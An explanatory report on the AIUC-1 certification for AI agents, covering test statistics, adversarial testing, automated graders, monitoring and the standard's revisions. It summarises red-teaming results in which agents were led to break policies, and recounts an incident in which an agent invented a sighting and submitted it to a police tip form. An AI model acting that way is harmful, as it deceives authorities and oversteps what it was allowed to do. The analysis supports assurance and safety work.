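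Similarly, LatticeFlow AI's *Tool Scope (Claude Managed Agent)* checks whether agents have only the tools they need, which is close to D003.1. Another check examines the system prompt. In a LatticeFlow AI example, a refund agent fails because its prompt tells it to help users "as best you can" and never lists what it may do. This is a fair finding about the agent's design, but an agent whose prompt had a clear list would pass even though it might not follow the list.

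Two of the checks fail whatever the customer does. The one for detecting departures from an approved plan starts no session and always gives a score of 0, because the platform has no such feature, according to LatticeFlow AI. It's useful for a buyer to know that the platform lacks this safeguard, but a report that lists it as a failed "evaluation" could give the impression that someone tested the agent.

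Only one of the 14 plainly involves attacking a running agent, and it concerns whether the agent stays within its intended use. An automated adversary talks with the agent over several turns, and a model then judges from the transcript whether the agent was hijacked.

Some controls can't be tested through an agent's behaviour because its maker carries them out. Examples are having a breach plan (E001 in AIUC-1), assessing the model supplier (E006) and recording where the agent processes data (E011). An auditor needs documents for these, although a drill can test a breach plan. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft on proving compliance by technical means, similarly excludes physical security and controls that require human judgement, such as decisions to accept a risk.

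### What is public about AIUC-1's tests

LatticeFlow's catalogue includes the January 2026 release of AIUC-1. In the latest available copy, from mid-June 2026, the entry's assessment layer contained only the note "No evaluation mapping defined yet". LatticeFlow AI's marketing lists AIUC-1 among the frameworks the company has turned into ready-to-run evaluations, so it may have tests that the catalogue entry didn't show.

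The standard itself gives little detail. The July 2026 text names one benchmark, ToxiGen, as an example of what testers might use to check for harmful outputs under C010. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. It is relevant to offensive content and bias, two of the six kinds of harmful output that C010 lists, but not to bad financial advice, deception or refunds.

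AIUC's automated tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Mindgard, which sells adversarial testing, says that the number describes coverage, that many scenarios are versions of the same attack, and that AIUC-1 leaves the specifics of testing to the auditor and the company. According to ai-era.pages.dev, the automation company UiPath mentioned more than 2,000 risk scenarios when it announced its certificate. The two figures may both be right if AIUC selects scenarios to suit each agent, but in that case a buyer can't assume that a certified agent faced all 5,000.

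AIUC hasn't set a public pass mark for any of the six third-party tests in the July text. The evidence requirements for D004.1, as copied on myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, call for a report that includes the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timeline for repairs, but they set no limit on failures. On paper, an agent that failed a third of its tests could meet D004 if the vendor recorded the failures and scheduled the repairs. AIUC may well apply stricter limits when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but any such limits aren't public.

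Failure rates for certified agents aren't generally public either. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certified company receives a badge for its website and an audit report that includes the evaluation results. Buyers usually see the badge first and should ask for the report. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look in particular at the testing behind the safety and society requirements.

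AIUC has some reason to keep the scenarios secret, since vendors could train their agents on published ones. This reason doesn't apply to pass marks, because knowing that an agent must complete no unauthorised refunds in 300 attempts doesn't help a vendor cheat. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades resistance to attack in five bands and reports how much a system's rate of safe responses falls under attack. AIUC could publish something similar.

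### What a clean run can show

An episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, with guests from AIUC, presented statistical testing and large simulations as a possible basis for measuring AI risk, because records of past losses go out of date as models change.

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

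(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 300 |
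| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | Up to 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 |

An agent that completes 5,000 trials without a failure could still fail six times a day in heavy use. Its true failure rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show which. To show that the agent fails no more than once a month, the tester would need about 900,000 trials without a failure.

A test can still show that an agent's failure rate is low if the agent fails a few times. With one failure in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. One failure in 5,000 trials therefore gives a bound of roughly 0.09 percent. A buyer would learn more from the number of failures and trials than from a report that the agent passed.

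An acceptance criterion of zero failures can also reject good agents. In a test of 300 trials, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing, which is as low as the assessor wants. But an agent with a rate of only 0.1 percent still has a 26 percent chance of failing the test. If the vendor can repeat the test until the agent passes, the result is weak evidence, because even an agent with the 1 percent rate will eventually pass by chance. The test report should therefore list every attempt.

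Splitting the trials among risks weakens the result for each one. If a tester divides 5,000 scenarios equally among 50 risks, each risk gets 100, and the bound for each is 3 percent instead of 0.06 percent. If the buyer wants to be 95 percent confident in all 50 bounds at once, each must meet a stricter standard, and the usual correction raises each bound to almost 7 percent. The 0.06 percent figure remains valid for the whole mixture of scenarios, but only in the proportions the tester chose, so it doesn't apply to an agent that mostly issues refunds.

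Testers don't need this arithmetic for a limit that ordinary software enforces. If the payment system rejects any refund over $50, a tester can learn more from trying $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01 than from trying 1,000 random amounts, because the software responds the same way every time. Statistics matter for the parts that depend on the model's judgement. Moving a rule from the prompt into the payment system therefore makes the agent safer and greatly reduces the testing it needs.

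### Why attacks break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Attacks on an agent satisfy neither condition.

Scenarios that are versions of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. Take 5,000 scenarios made up of 250 techniques with 20 wordings each. If the wordings of a technique always gave the same result, the tester would really have 250 trials, and the bound would be 1.2 percent. In practice the results are partly related. Survey statisticians handle this with a standard formula for the effective number of trials:

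effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of wordings per technique, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 wordings and ρ at 0.5, 5,000 trials are equivalent to about 476 independent ones, and the bound is 0.6 percent, ten times the headline figure. Mindgard says the scenarios include many versions of the same attack, which suggests that some correction of this kind applies to AIUC's library. Calculating it would require the number of techniques and the results for each, which AIUC hasn't published.

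Running each scenario only once is also a problem, because an agent may fail only some of the time. If a certain request gets past the agent one time in ten, a single run misses the weakness 90 percent of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Attackers look for a request that works and then use it repeatedly, rather than picking requests at random. If an agent resisted 4,999 of 5,000 scenarios and attackers learned which one it failed, its failure rate against people who used that scenario might be close to 100 percent. The bound covers new requests that resemble the library, but not requests from someone searching for a way around the agent's defences.

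*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a large public competition held in 2025. Participants tried to make 22 agents break stated policies in 44 realistic deployment scenarios, for example by disclosing private data or carrying out a forbidden financial transaction. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

About 3 percent of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Zou and colleagues then turned successful attacks into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Nearly all the models broke the policy for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably more robust.

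These agents ran on models from early 2025, so the rates don't apply to current models, but the success rate per attempt will probably still differ from the success rate per attacker. For attacks, a more useful acceptance criterion would be a level of effort, such as "no unauthorised refund after 40 hours of work by two skilled testers". A buyer would learn what kind of attacker the agent withstood, though not its failure rate.

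The competition also found attacks that no fixed library would have contained. Mindgard says testing for AIUC-1 typically combines automated scenarios with people who try to break the agent in other ways. The human testing deserves more attention than the number 5,000. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a small number of testing methods can produce false confidence in many places at once. If every certified agent is tested against the same library, they could all share any weakness the library misses.

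### Faulty tests and unreliable graders

A test with enough trials can still measure the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined widely used agent benchmarks and found that errors in task design or scoring could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms.

Their best example, which is close to the refund agent, is τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, including requests from airline passengers. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for instance because the passenger's ticket can't be changed, so the correct final database is the same as the original. An agent that did nothing therefore passed these tasks and scored 38 percent on the airline set. A certificate based on such a test could go to an agent that doesn't work. The legitimate refunds in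 the example above guard against this error.

An agent can complete a task unsafely. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak data, and Singapore AISI (2026) recommends evaluating capability and safety separately. Agents often have access to more data than a task needs so that they can search it, and they work over many turns. An agent that issued the correct refund but included another customer's address in the confirmation email would pass a test that checked only the refund.

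Scoring thousands of runs by hand is expensive, so testers often use another model as a grader. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how well this works in *AgentRewardBench* (2025). They had experts label 1,302 recordings of agents doing tasks on websites, then compared those labels with the ones from 12 automated graders. No grader was best across all five sets of tasks. Even for the best graders, about 30 percent of the runs they marked as successful had failed. Fixed rules, by contrast, often marked successful runs as failures.

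The study used models from 2024 and early 2025 and looked at success on tasks, so its exact rates are weak evidence of how well a current model detects unsafe actions. But assessors who use an automated grader should measure its error rate on their own material, because its errors affect the results. If a grader catches a proportion s of real violations and records none in n trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/(n × s). With 300 trials and a grader that misses half the violations, the bound is 2 percent, twice what it would be if the grader missed none. A grader that wrongly flags 2 percent of safe runs will produce about 100 flags in 5,000 trials of a perfectly safe agent, and someone has to review each one.

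To verify a refund, the tester can check the payment ledger and doesn't need a grader. Graders are more useful for questions that require reading, such as whether the agent gave misleading advice, and for finding runs where the agent got the right result by a shortcut. NIST found that its automated transcript review detected such shortcuts more reliably when the reviewing model had information about the intended solution. NIST still expects evaluators to combine such tools with manual inspection, for example by having the tool choose which transcripts people read first.

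With that approach, people read mostly the runs that the tool flagged, so they can overlook violations it missed. Assessors should also read a random sample of the runs that passed. The rule of three applies here as well. If a grader passes 4,950 of 5,000 runs and people find no violations in a random sample of 300 of those, up to 1 percent of the passed runs, or about 50, could still contain one.

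## Evidence from agents in use

A test result describes one version of an agent on the day of the test. The agent and its surroundings change while it is in use, so a buyer who wants to know whether the result still holds needs a record of those changes and evidence from the agent's ordinary work.

### Why a test result ages

Suppose the refund agent passes its tests on March 1. A week later, the provider replaces the agent's model with a newer version. The vendor then rewrites part of the prompt and adds a tool that sends gift cards. In April, someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in a customer's email. The new attack would make the March result out of date even if nobody had changed the agent.

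UMass Chan Medical School limits the findings in each of its AI assessment reports to the system version, configuration, group of learners and intended use it examined. Each report also includes considerations for reassessment.

An update from the provider can change the model's judgement about which customers deserve a refund, and there is no setting where someone could see the change. A $50 cap in the payment software is easier to verify, because it changes only when someone edits it and anyone with access can check it.

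### Quarterly tests within a twelve-month certificate

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and the vendor must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin. The tests correspond to the six requirements for third-party testing. They also exercise some of the safeguards behind the other 45 requirements, but for many of those requirements, the policies, contracts and review records are not checked until the annual reassessment.

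Three months is a short interval for an audit scheme, but software can change many times within it. A vendor that updates its agent every week releases about 13 versions between tests, and the testers see only one of them. If a harmful change arrives on a random day, the next test is about 45 days away on average, and an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day will take 450,000 in that time. If each round of tests has only an even chance of exposing the fault, the average delay before it is found rises to about four and a half months.

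### When a quarterly test fails

The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 requires the vendor to record failures in quarterly tests and track repairs, but it has no rule on how a failure affects the certificate. Fin describes quarterly testing as a condition of the certificate's validity, which could mean taking the test or passing it. AIUC covers re-certification in separate guidance, so a buyer should ask the vendor for the current rules on failures, including how long repairs may take and who informs customers.

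A buyer is unlikely to learn of a failure from the certificate because, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. A large customer could also require the vendor by contract to send each quarter's results and report any serious failure within days.

Bodies that certify management systems have more explicit procedures for suspending certificates. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) for certifiers of AI management systems. The checklist makes the certifier responsible for decisions to suspend or restore a certificate. Under TÜV NORD's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, the person who decides on a suspension can't be one of the auditors. That separation would be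 harder under AIUC-1 because AIUC both runs the tests and issues the certificate, though it could still assign the two jobs to different staff.

Another certifier, PJR, publishes its deadlines. If a client hasn't submitted acceptable corrective action, PJR sends a letter giving it 30 more days, and it withdraws the certificate about 135 days after the audit. That is longer than the interval between AIUC's tests and far too slow for an agent that strangers can talk into improper refunds, though it may be reasonable for a missing policy document. The vendor could switch off the refund tool the same day and still let the agent look up orders.

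AIUC suggested to the Financial Stability Board that an assurance record show a system's current status, including whether it is restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. AIUC meant this for financial institutions' own records, but buyers would learn much more from a public register of certified agents with the same labels than they do from a badge.

### The operating envelope and material changes

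AIUC's definition of the operating envelope covers the agent's tasks, tools, limits and data, the parties it may deal with, the conditions for monitoring it and the rules for passing a problem to a person. The refund agent's envelope might allow it to refund past orders from one retailer's customers, up to $50 each, if the log is working and a manager is available for anything over $30.

AIUC proposes defining a material change as one "reasonably capable" of altering the system's risk or importance, the effectiveness of a control, the envelope, or an earlier conclusion about the system. A company would therefore have to judge a change by its possible effects, without waiting for harm or a bad test result.

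A change can be material and still leave the agent inside its envelope. A new model version, for example, may do the same tasks under the same limits, but its behaviour needs testing again. Raising the refund cap to $500 takes the agent outside its envelope even though the model is the same. AIUC would have the institution reconsider whether to deploy the agent before using the higher cap.

AIUC's list of triggers is long, and AIUC says it is incomplete. The table groups the triggers and gives examples for the refund agent. AIUC doesn't match triggers to requirements, so the last column only illustrates where an assessor might begin.

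| What changes | Example | AIUC-1 requirements to reassess first |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The provider replaces the model | All six third-party tests |
| Prompts, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | The vendor rewrites the refund rules in the prompt | C004, D001 to D004 |
| Data sources, rights or sensitivity | The agent starts reading old customer chats | A003, A005, A006 |
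| Tools, permissions, authority or approval thresholds | The agent can now send gift cards | B006, D003, D004 |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent hands some cases to a second agent | A003, B006, D003, E015 |
| Monitoring, recovery or human oversight | The log no longer includes blocked calls | D003, E015 |
| Hosting or critical suppliers | The vendor moves to another cloud provider | B008, E005, E006, E011 |
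| Scale, geography, customers or purpose | The retailer starts selling in another country | C001, E012 |
| Threats, incidents, declining performance or new abilities | A researcher publishes a new attack | B001, B002, C001 |

AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment, in which the company identifies the risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals that a change affects, and reassesses only those if it can show that the rest are unaffected. This is a practical approach because if every edit to a prompt required a full audit, vendors would put off edits, including the ones that fix safety problems.

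The hard part is showing that the rest is unaffected. Engineers can show that the refund rules and the model are identical after the move to another cloud provider, but when the model or prompt changes, there may be no clear boundary between what the change affects and what it doesn't. Given how much the end of the prompt mattered in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, a vendor that rewrites the prompt to make the agent friendlier can't assume that its tool calls are as safe as before. Targeted retesting suits changes that ordinary software keeps separate from the model. After a change to the model or prompt, the vendor should retest the affected area in depth and run a smaller sample of every other test.

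### A 10 percent shift in evaluation results

AIUC's examples of changes that need approval under E004 include selecting a model. But a provider may update a model without changing its name, and the vendor might not count that as selecting one. In that case, AIUC's last example, a shift of "+/-10% performance on evals", is the trigger most likely to apply. It is sensible that this covers improvements as well as declines, because a sudden jump may mean that a test has stopped working.

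AIUC doesn't specify whether the 10 percent applies to an average or to each risk. The difference matters in this hypothetical update, where the vendor runs 1,000 trials before and after:

| Test group | Trials | Failures before | Failures after | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 300 | 18 | 9 | 94% to 97% |
| Out-of-scope outputs | 200 | 20 | 10 | 90% to 95% |
| Hallucinations | 300 | 36 | 24 | 88% to 92% |
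| Unsafe tool calls | 200 | 2 | 14 | 99% to 93% |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 57 | 92.4% to 94.3% |

After the update, the agent makes unsafe tool calls seven times as often. The overall pass rate still rises by about two points, so the update looks like a modest improvement and the change stays well under the threshold. If 200 people a month try to get an improper refund and the test is representative, the number who succeed rises from 2 to 14.

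It would be better to set a separate acceptance criterion for each serious risk, and to require approval whenever a result no longer meets it, whatever the average does. Applying the 10 percent threshold to each group's pass rate would miss the problem with unsafe tool calls, where the rate changed by only six points. Applying it to failures would catch that problem but also flag almost everything else, because one extra failure in a group that had two is a 50 percent increase.

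The choice of baseline also matters. If the vendor compares each update with the one before, four updates in a row could each lower the pass rate by 6 percent without reaching the threshold, and together lower it by 22 percent. Comparing every update with the version that the auditor assessed would reveal the combined drop.

Using test results as the trigger is also circular. The vendor has to run the evaluations to find out whether the results moved, but C002 calls for pre-deployment tests only when a change already needs review or approval. A vendor that doesn't test small updates will never see a shift. The definition of material change that AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board avoids this problem because a company can judge what a change could do before running any test. AIUC could use that definition in E004 and keep the 10 percent figure as a backstop.

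### What monitoring adds and what it misses

Monitoring supplements adversarial testing with evidence of how an agent behaves with real customers, who combine requests in ways that no tester thought of.

Under AIUC-1's monitoring requirements, a company should look for hostile inputs (B002), attempts by the agent to reach unauthorised services (B006), suspicious tool calls (D003) and connections by outside parties (E009), and keep activity logs (E015). Regular sampling of outputs (C008) is optional, so a certified company may watch more closely for intruders than for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

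Logs become more useful when the vendor also records what people did about the agent's decisions. If staff reversed 2 percent of the agent's refunds in March and 6 percent in April, something has changed, even if nobody has reported an incident.

AIUC's proposed definition of an incident covers events where AI causes or materially contributes to harm, financial loss, a legal breach, disruption, an unauthorised action or a material control failure. A near miss is an event that could reasonably have become an incident but didn't, because someone noticed in time, a control worked or other circumstances prevented it. Near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone loses money. AIUC suggests recording which control prevented or limited the loss. If the payment cap stopped 48 of 50 improper refunds, the vendor knows that its other safeguards rarely stop such refunds and that raising the cap would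 be dangerous.

Incident counts are a poor way to compare vendors. Ten incidents in a million refunds is a better record than five in 10,000. A vendor that monitors its agents more closely will also find more incidents, so the vendor that reports the fewest may have the worst monitoring.

Monitoring also misses harms that trigger no alert or complaint. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a customer that an order doesn't qualify for a refund, and the customer believes it. The log contains a polite conversation and no tool call, and the retailer loses no money. To find such cases, someone has to sample the refused requests and check them against the order history.

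A vendor can estimate how much it is missing if it has two separate ways of finding errors. Imagine that alerts catch 20 wrong refunds in a quarter, an accountant checking the payment ledger catches 15, and 5 are on both lists. The alerts caught 5 of the accountant's 15, or a third. If they caught the same share of all wrong refunds, the total was about 60:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together, the two lists contain 30 distinct errors, so about 30 more went unnoticed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent, and the estimate is too low if both tend to catch the same conspicuous errors. Recording how each incident came to light, as AIUC proposes, would supply some of the data the method needs.

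Undetected harms also affect later tests. Schellman says that AIUC's thousands of adversarial scenarios derive from real-world incidents. This is a sensible way to keep tests realistic, but only incidents that someone has noticed can become scenarios.

### Surveillance audits and continuous monitoring

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. In the example timeline in *Module 5* of StartISO's online course, auditors carry out surveillance audits 10 and 22 months after certification and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certifier can suspend the certificate for a major nonconformity or if the company doesn't cooperate.

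Over three years, an AIUC-1 certificate holder goes through about three annual audits and at least twelve rounds of tests. These serve a different purpose from ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audits, which check whether the vendor's management system still conforms to that standard. A surveillance auditor might find, for instance, that the vendor changed its model four times but reassessed the risks only once. A quarterly test of the agent wouldn't reveal that, because the current version might pass. Zeltser advises buyers to check for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 for a similar reason.

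The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme has a level for continuous monitoring, above those for self-assessment and third-party audits. This level is meant to replace occasional inspection with automated checks at short intervals. For the refund agent, a program could compare the live model version, tool list and refund cap with the certified configuration every hour. This check would have detected the gift-card tool on the day the vendor added it.

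Checking settings in this way can't show whether a new model behaves worse. To detect that, the vendor could spread its tests over the quarter, running 50 trials a day for a total of about 4,550. If an update made the agent fail 5 percent of trials, the vendor would have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. A fault that appears once in 1,000 trials would take 20 days to show up on average. Frequent small tests are therefore good at catching large changes quickly, but a long quarterly test with human attackers is still needed to find rare or well-hidden faults.

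### A false tip to the police

An agent can cause trouble without breaking any of its instructions, as an incident reported by Anthropic shows. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that someone had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a tip form run by the Philadelphia Police Department. The agent wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators.

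The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Brinsa doesn't describe the agent as certified, so the case is evidence about the kinds of controls such an agent needs, not about how well any certificate works.

The cause was a gap in the list of forbidden actions. An operating envelope instead lists what the agent may do. If an envelope had allowed the agent to read any page but submit forms only on test sites, nobody would have needed to anticipate police tip lines. In AIUC-1, B006 (on authorised services) and D003 (on tool calls) cover this kind of restriction. Listing every site the agent may visit is impractical when it visits random webpages, but its browser could block form submissions except on a short list of sites. Human approval for sensitive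 actions, which is optional under D003, would have been another safeguard.

Several kinds of evidence could have revealed the gap beforehand. An auditor reading the instructions could have asked what the agent was allowed to send to outsiders. A tester could have built a mock tip line and counted how often the agent submitted something false. The log of an earlier run might have shown forms going to real organisations, if it recorded each submission and its contents. A measure of completed tasks would have been misleading, because it would have included the submitted form.

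Under AIUC's definitions, this was an incident if the submission was unauthorised and a near miss if it was allowed. The list of prohibitions arguably allowed it, which would make it a near miss that circumstances kept from causing harm. Under an envelope that allowed only reading, it was unauthorised and therefore an incident, even though the tip had no effect. Two companies could log the same event differently, and their incident rates could not then be compared. Investigators never saw the tip, so they had no reason to complain about it, and the agent's own records were probably the best chance of finding it.

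## How frameworks are revised and numbered

AIUC changes the standard every quarter, so an agent that has not changed since its audit can still fall behind. The record of these changes helps buyers work out what a certificate from a given month covered, and gives some idea of how quickly AIUC responds to new kinds of agents and attacks.

### AIUC-1's releases since 2025

| Release | Main changes | Active requirements |
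|---|---|---|
| 2025 launch | First edition | 51 |
| January 2026 | Changes to 26 requirements, new controls for voice agents, two mergers | 49 |
| April 15, 2026 | Changes to 14 requirements and 23 controls, mainly on tool connections and agent identity | 49 |
| July 15, 2026 | Changes to 8 requirements and 41 controls, with two new requirements aimed largely at coding agents | 51 |

Voice agents raise problems that a standard written for text can miss. For example, a caller can't see a label on a screen, so the agent has to say aloud that it is an AI. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to earn an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Aguardic, and ai-era.pages.dev lists it as a technical contributor to the standard. Its help was probably useful because few outsiders know as much about voice agents, but buyers should know that a certificate holder helped write the rules.

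CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* summarises the April release as a move towards approved tools, verified identities, logged actions and monitored third parties. It lists the 14 requirements and 23 controls as "updated or added", without separating new duties from reworded ones. The July text covers all four themes, but its provisions on identity are optional. Under A003, a company may give each agent an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, publish an "agent card" listing the agent's tools and permissions, and prevent an agent from silently inheriting the higher permissions of the agent that called it. CraftedTrust expects verified identity to matter more to buyers, but they will have to ask about it separately because a certified agent may have none of these features.

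A008, one of July's two new requirements, addresses a common accident in which a developer pastes a configuration file containing a password into a coding agent. The company should detect credentials in what users submit, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any that the agent needs. AIUC says one way to do this is to fetch a password only when a tool call needs it, so that it is never in the text the model works from. The other new requirement, B010, covers the security of the generated code.

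The number of requirements AIUC changed fell from 26 to 14 to 8 over the three 2026 releases, while the number of controls it changed rose from 23 in April to 41 in July. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but the figures are consistent with the standard's outcomes becoming stable while its detailed measures keep changing. A company that tracks only the requirements could miss much of what AIUC changes.

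AIUC scheduled the next release for October 15, 2026. Bramwell reported the joint offering with AICPA on October 19, so a buyer who receives the joint report should check which release its AIUC-1 part used.

### Two different totals of 51

The requirement codes make it possible to reconstruct the count for each risk area:

| Risk area | Launch | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 7 | 7 | 8 |
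| B. Security | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| C. Safety | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D. Reliability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E. Accountability | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| F. Society | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 51 |

In January, AIUC merged E007, on documenting approvals of system changes, into E004, and E014, on sharing transparency reports, into E017. In July it added A008 and B010. The launch and July editions therefore share 49 requirement numbers, and each has two that the other lacks. Of the 53 numbers AIUC has issued, 51 are active and two are retired.

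The launch and July editions have the same number of requirements, so an undated count doesn't show which edition it refers to. For example, *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, Adversis' unofficial index to the standard, has a heading that fits both. A reader can tell the editions apart by looking for A008.

AIUC has also rewritten more than the total shows. The three 2026 releases affected at least 28 requirements, counting the 26 from January plus A008 and B010, which didn't exist then. They affected 48 if no requirement changed more than once. AIUC has therefore changed more than half the requirements in the text that a late 2025 certificate was issued against, even though the total is the same.

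Mergers also affect scores. Suppose a company names someone to approve each change but keeps no record of the approvals. Before January, it might have passed E004 and failed E007. Now it fails only E004, so it still has one failure. A company that neither named an approver nor kept records would have gone from two failures to one without improving how it works.

### Why retired numbers stay in the list

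AIUC keeps E007 and E014 in the July text, marked as retired, with a note on where each one went. Someone who finds E007 in a 2025 audit report can follow the note to E004. If AIUC had reused the number for a new requirement, that reader might think the auditor had examined the new requirement and passed it.

NIST keeps the numbers of withdrawn controls in SP 800-53. When it withdrew AC-13, on supervising access controls, it moved the content into AC-2 and AU-6 and left a pointer to them under the old number.

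When ISO revised ISO/IEC 27001, its standard for managing information security, in 2022, it rearranged the annex of controls and restarted the numbering. A.8.1 covered responsibility for assets in the 2013 edition and now covers laptops, phones and other user devices. If an old spreadsheet cites "A.8.1" without a year, a reader may look it up in the 2022 edition and find the wrong control.

AIUC's practice doesn't fully prevent this problem, because AIUC also changes the meaning of numbers still in use. In January, according to LatticeFlow, E005 was titled "Assess cloud vs on-prem processing" and called for criteria for choosing cloud providers and for deciding when to process data on the company's own machines. In July, E005 was titled "Document data storage security" and called for a description of how the company stores data safely. The factors to consider, such as data sensitivity and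 operational needs, stayed the same, but what the company had to do changed. A company could have good criteria for choosing a cloud provider but no description of how it secures stored data.

When AIUC rewrote E005, it kept the number but replaced most of the duty. The case for a new number was stronger there than for E007, which AIUC retired even though the duty to record approvals continued under E004.

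AIUC retitled five other requirements between January and July, and most of the changes look like clarifications. The titles of B008 and E015 now refer to the AI system instead of the model, which fits AIUC's view that an assessor should examine the whole deployed system. C005 changed from "customer-defined" to "agent-specific" high-risk outputs, a clearer name for risks that the certified company defines itself. But C012, which requires outside tests of these risks, still has "customer-defined risk" in its title.

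A reference to an AIUC-1 requirement should therefore include both the number and the release, such as "E005, July 15, 2026 release". Certificates should also include the release, which would match AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board on assurance records.

A buyer or anyone else investigating a failed agent in 2028 would need the text of the release and AIUC's online registry, including its rules on which requirements apply, as it stood at the time of the audit. AIUC should therefore keep dated copies of the registry as well as the requirements.

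### References to older editions

A framework can also go out of date when somebody else revises a document it cites. B001 suggests that a company base its list of adversarial risks on NIST AI 100-2e2023, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. NIST replaced that edition in March 2025. AIUC cites the 2025 edition in its submission's references, but the standard it attached still cites the older one.

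The reference is still outdated despite frequent releases. NIST published the newer edition four months before AIUC launched in July 2025, so AIUC has had several opportunities to update it.

The practical harm is probably small. AIUC cites the taxonomy as an example, so a company can use the 2025 edition and still meet B001. But a company that uses the edition AIUC cites will start from a list without the short section on agent security that NIST included in 2025, and its testers would have to find agent-specific attacks in another source.

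Under ISO's convention, when a standard cites a document with a date, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies. A dated reference can become outdated, but an undated one lets another organisation change a company's duties without any decision by the standard's owner. Dated references suit an audit better because the auditor and the company need to know in advance which requirements apply, but the owner must check every citation before each release.

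### How a revision is made

AIUC collects proposed changes, has its consortium review them, takes comments and then publishes the release. According to Aguardic, the consortium includes more than 100 heads of information security at Fortune 500 companies, as well as technical contributors from Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic. Heads of information security buy agents and see attacks on them, so they are well placed to notice a missing security control. They have less reason to notice harms to people who deal with an agent but didn't buy it, such as a shopper who is wrongly denied a refund.

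The quarterly schedule limits how long anyone can study a proposal. AICPA, by comparison, is taking public comments on its draft SOC 2 criteria until January 15, 2027. Umesh reported the consultation on October 29, 2026, so the public has at least 78 days to respond. AIUC has about 91 days between releases. If it allowed 78 days for comments, it would have less than two weeks to write and review the proposals, address the comments and publish the result.

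The July text has some flaws that longer review tends to catch, including the old NIST reference, the leftover title of C012, and the omission of new tools from E004's list of changes needing approval. None is serious alone, but together they suggest that AIUC would benefit from checking the whole standard for consistency, perhaps once a year.

AIUC publishes a history of its changes on its own site and on GitHub, a service where developers share code and track revisions. Outsiders can compare releases, but they see a change only after AIUC has made it, whereas a public consultation lets people object beforehand.

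### Certificates that outlast a release

With a new release every quarter, a 12-month AIUC-1 certificate may be four releases behind by the time it expires.

According to ai-era.pages.dev, UiPath earned its certificate in March 2026, four months before A008 and B010 existed. If the certificate runs for the usual 12 months, it will remain valid until March 2027, although the original audit can't have covered either requirement. UiPath may already have had the safeguards or added them since, but a buyer would have to ask the company to find out.

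AIUC could publish a release while an audit is under way. The steps from gap assessment to certificate take about four to eight weeks, and quarterly releases are 13 weeks apart. If companies start at random times, a release will come out during about 31 to 62 percent of audits. The company and its auditor should therefore agree at the start which release applies.

Owners of other frameworks set dates for switching from one edition to the next. The AICPA issued new SOC 2 criteria in August 2017 and required them for reports on periods ending on or after December 15, 2018, according to Baker Tilly's *System and Organization Controls (SOC)*. Until then, accountants could keep using the 2016 version.

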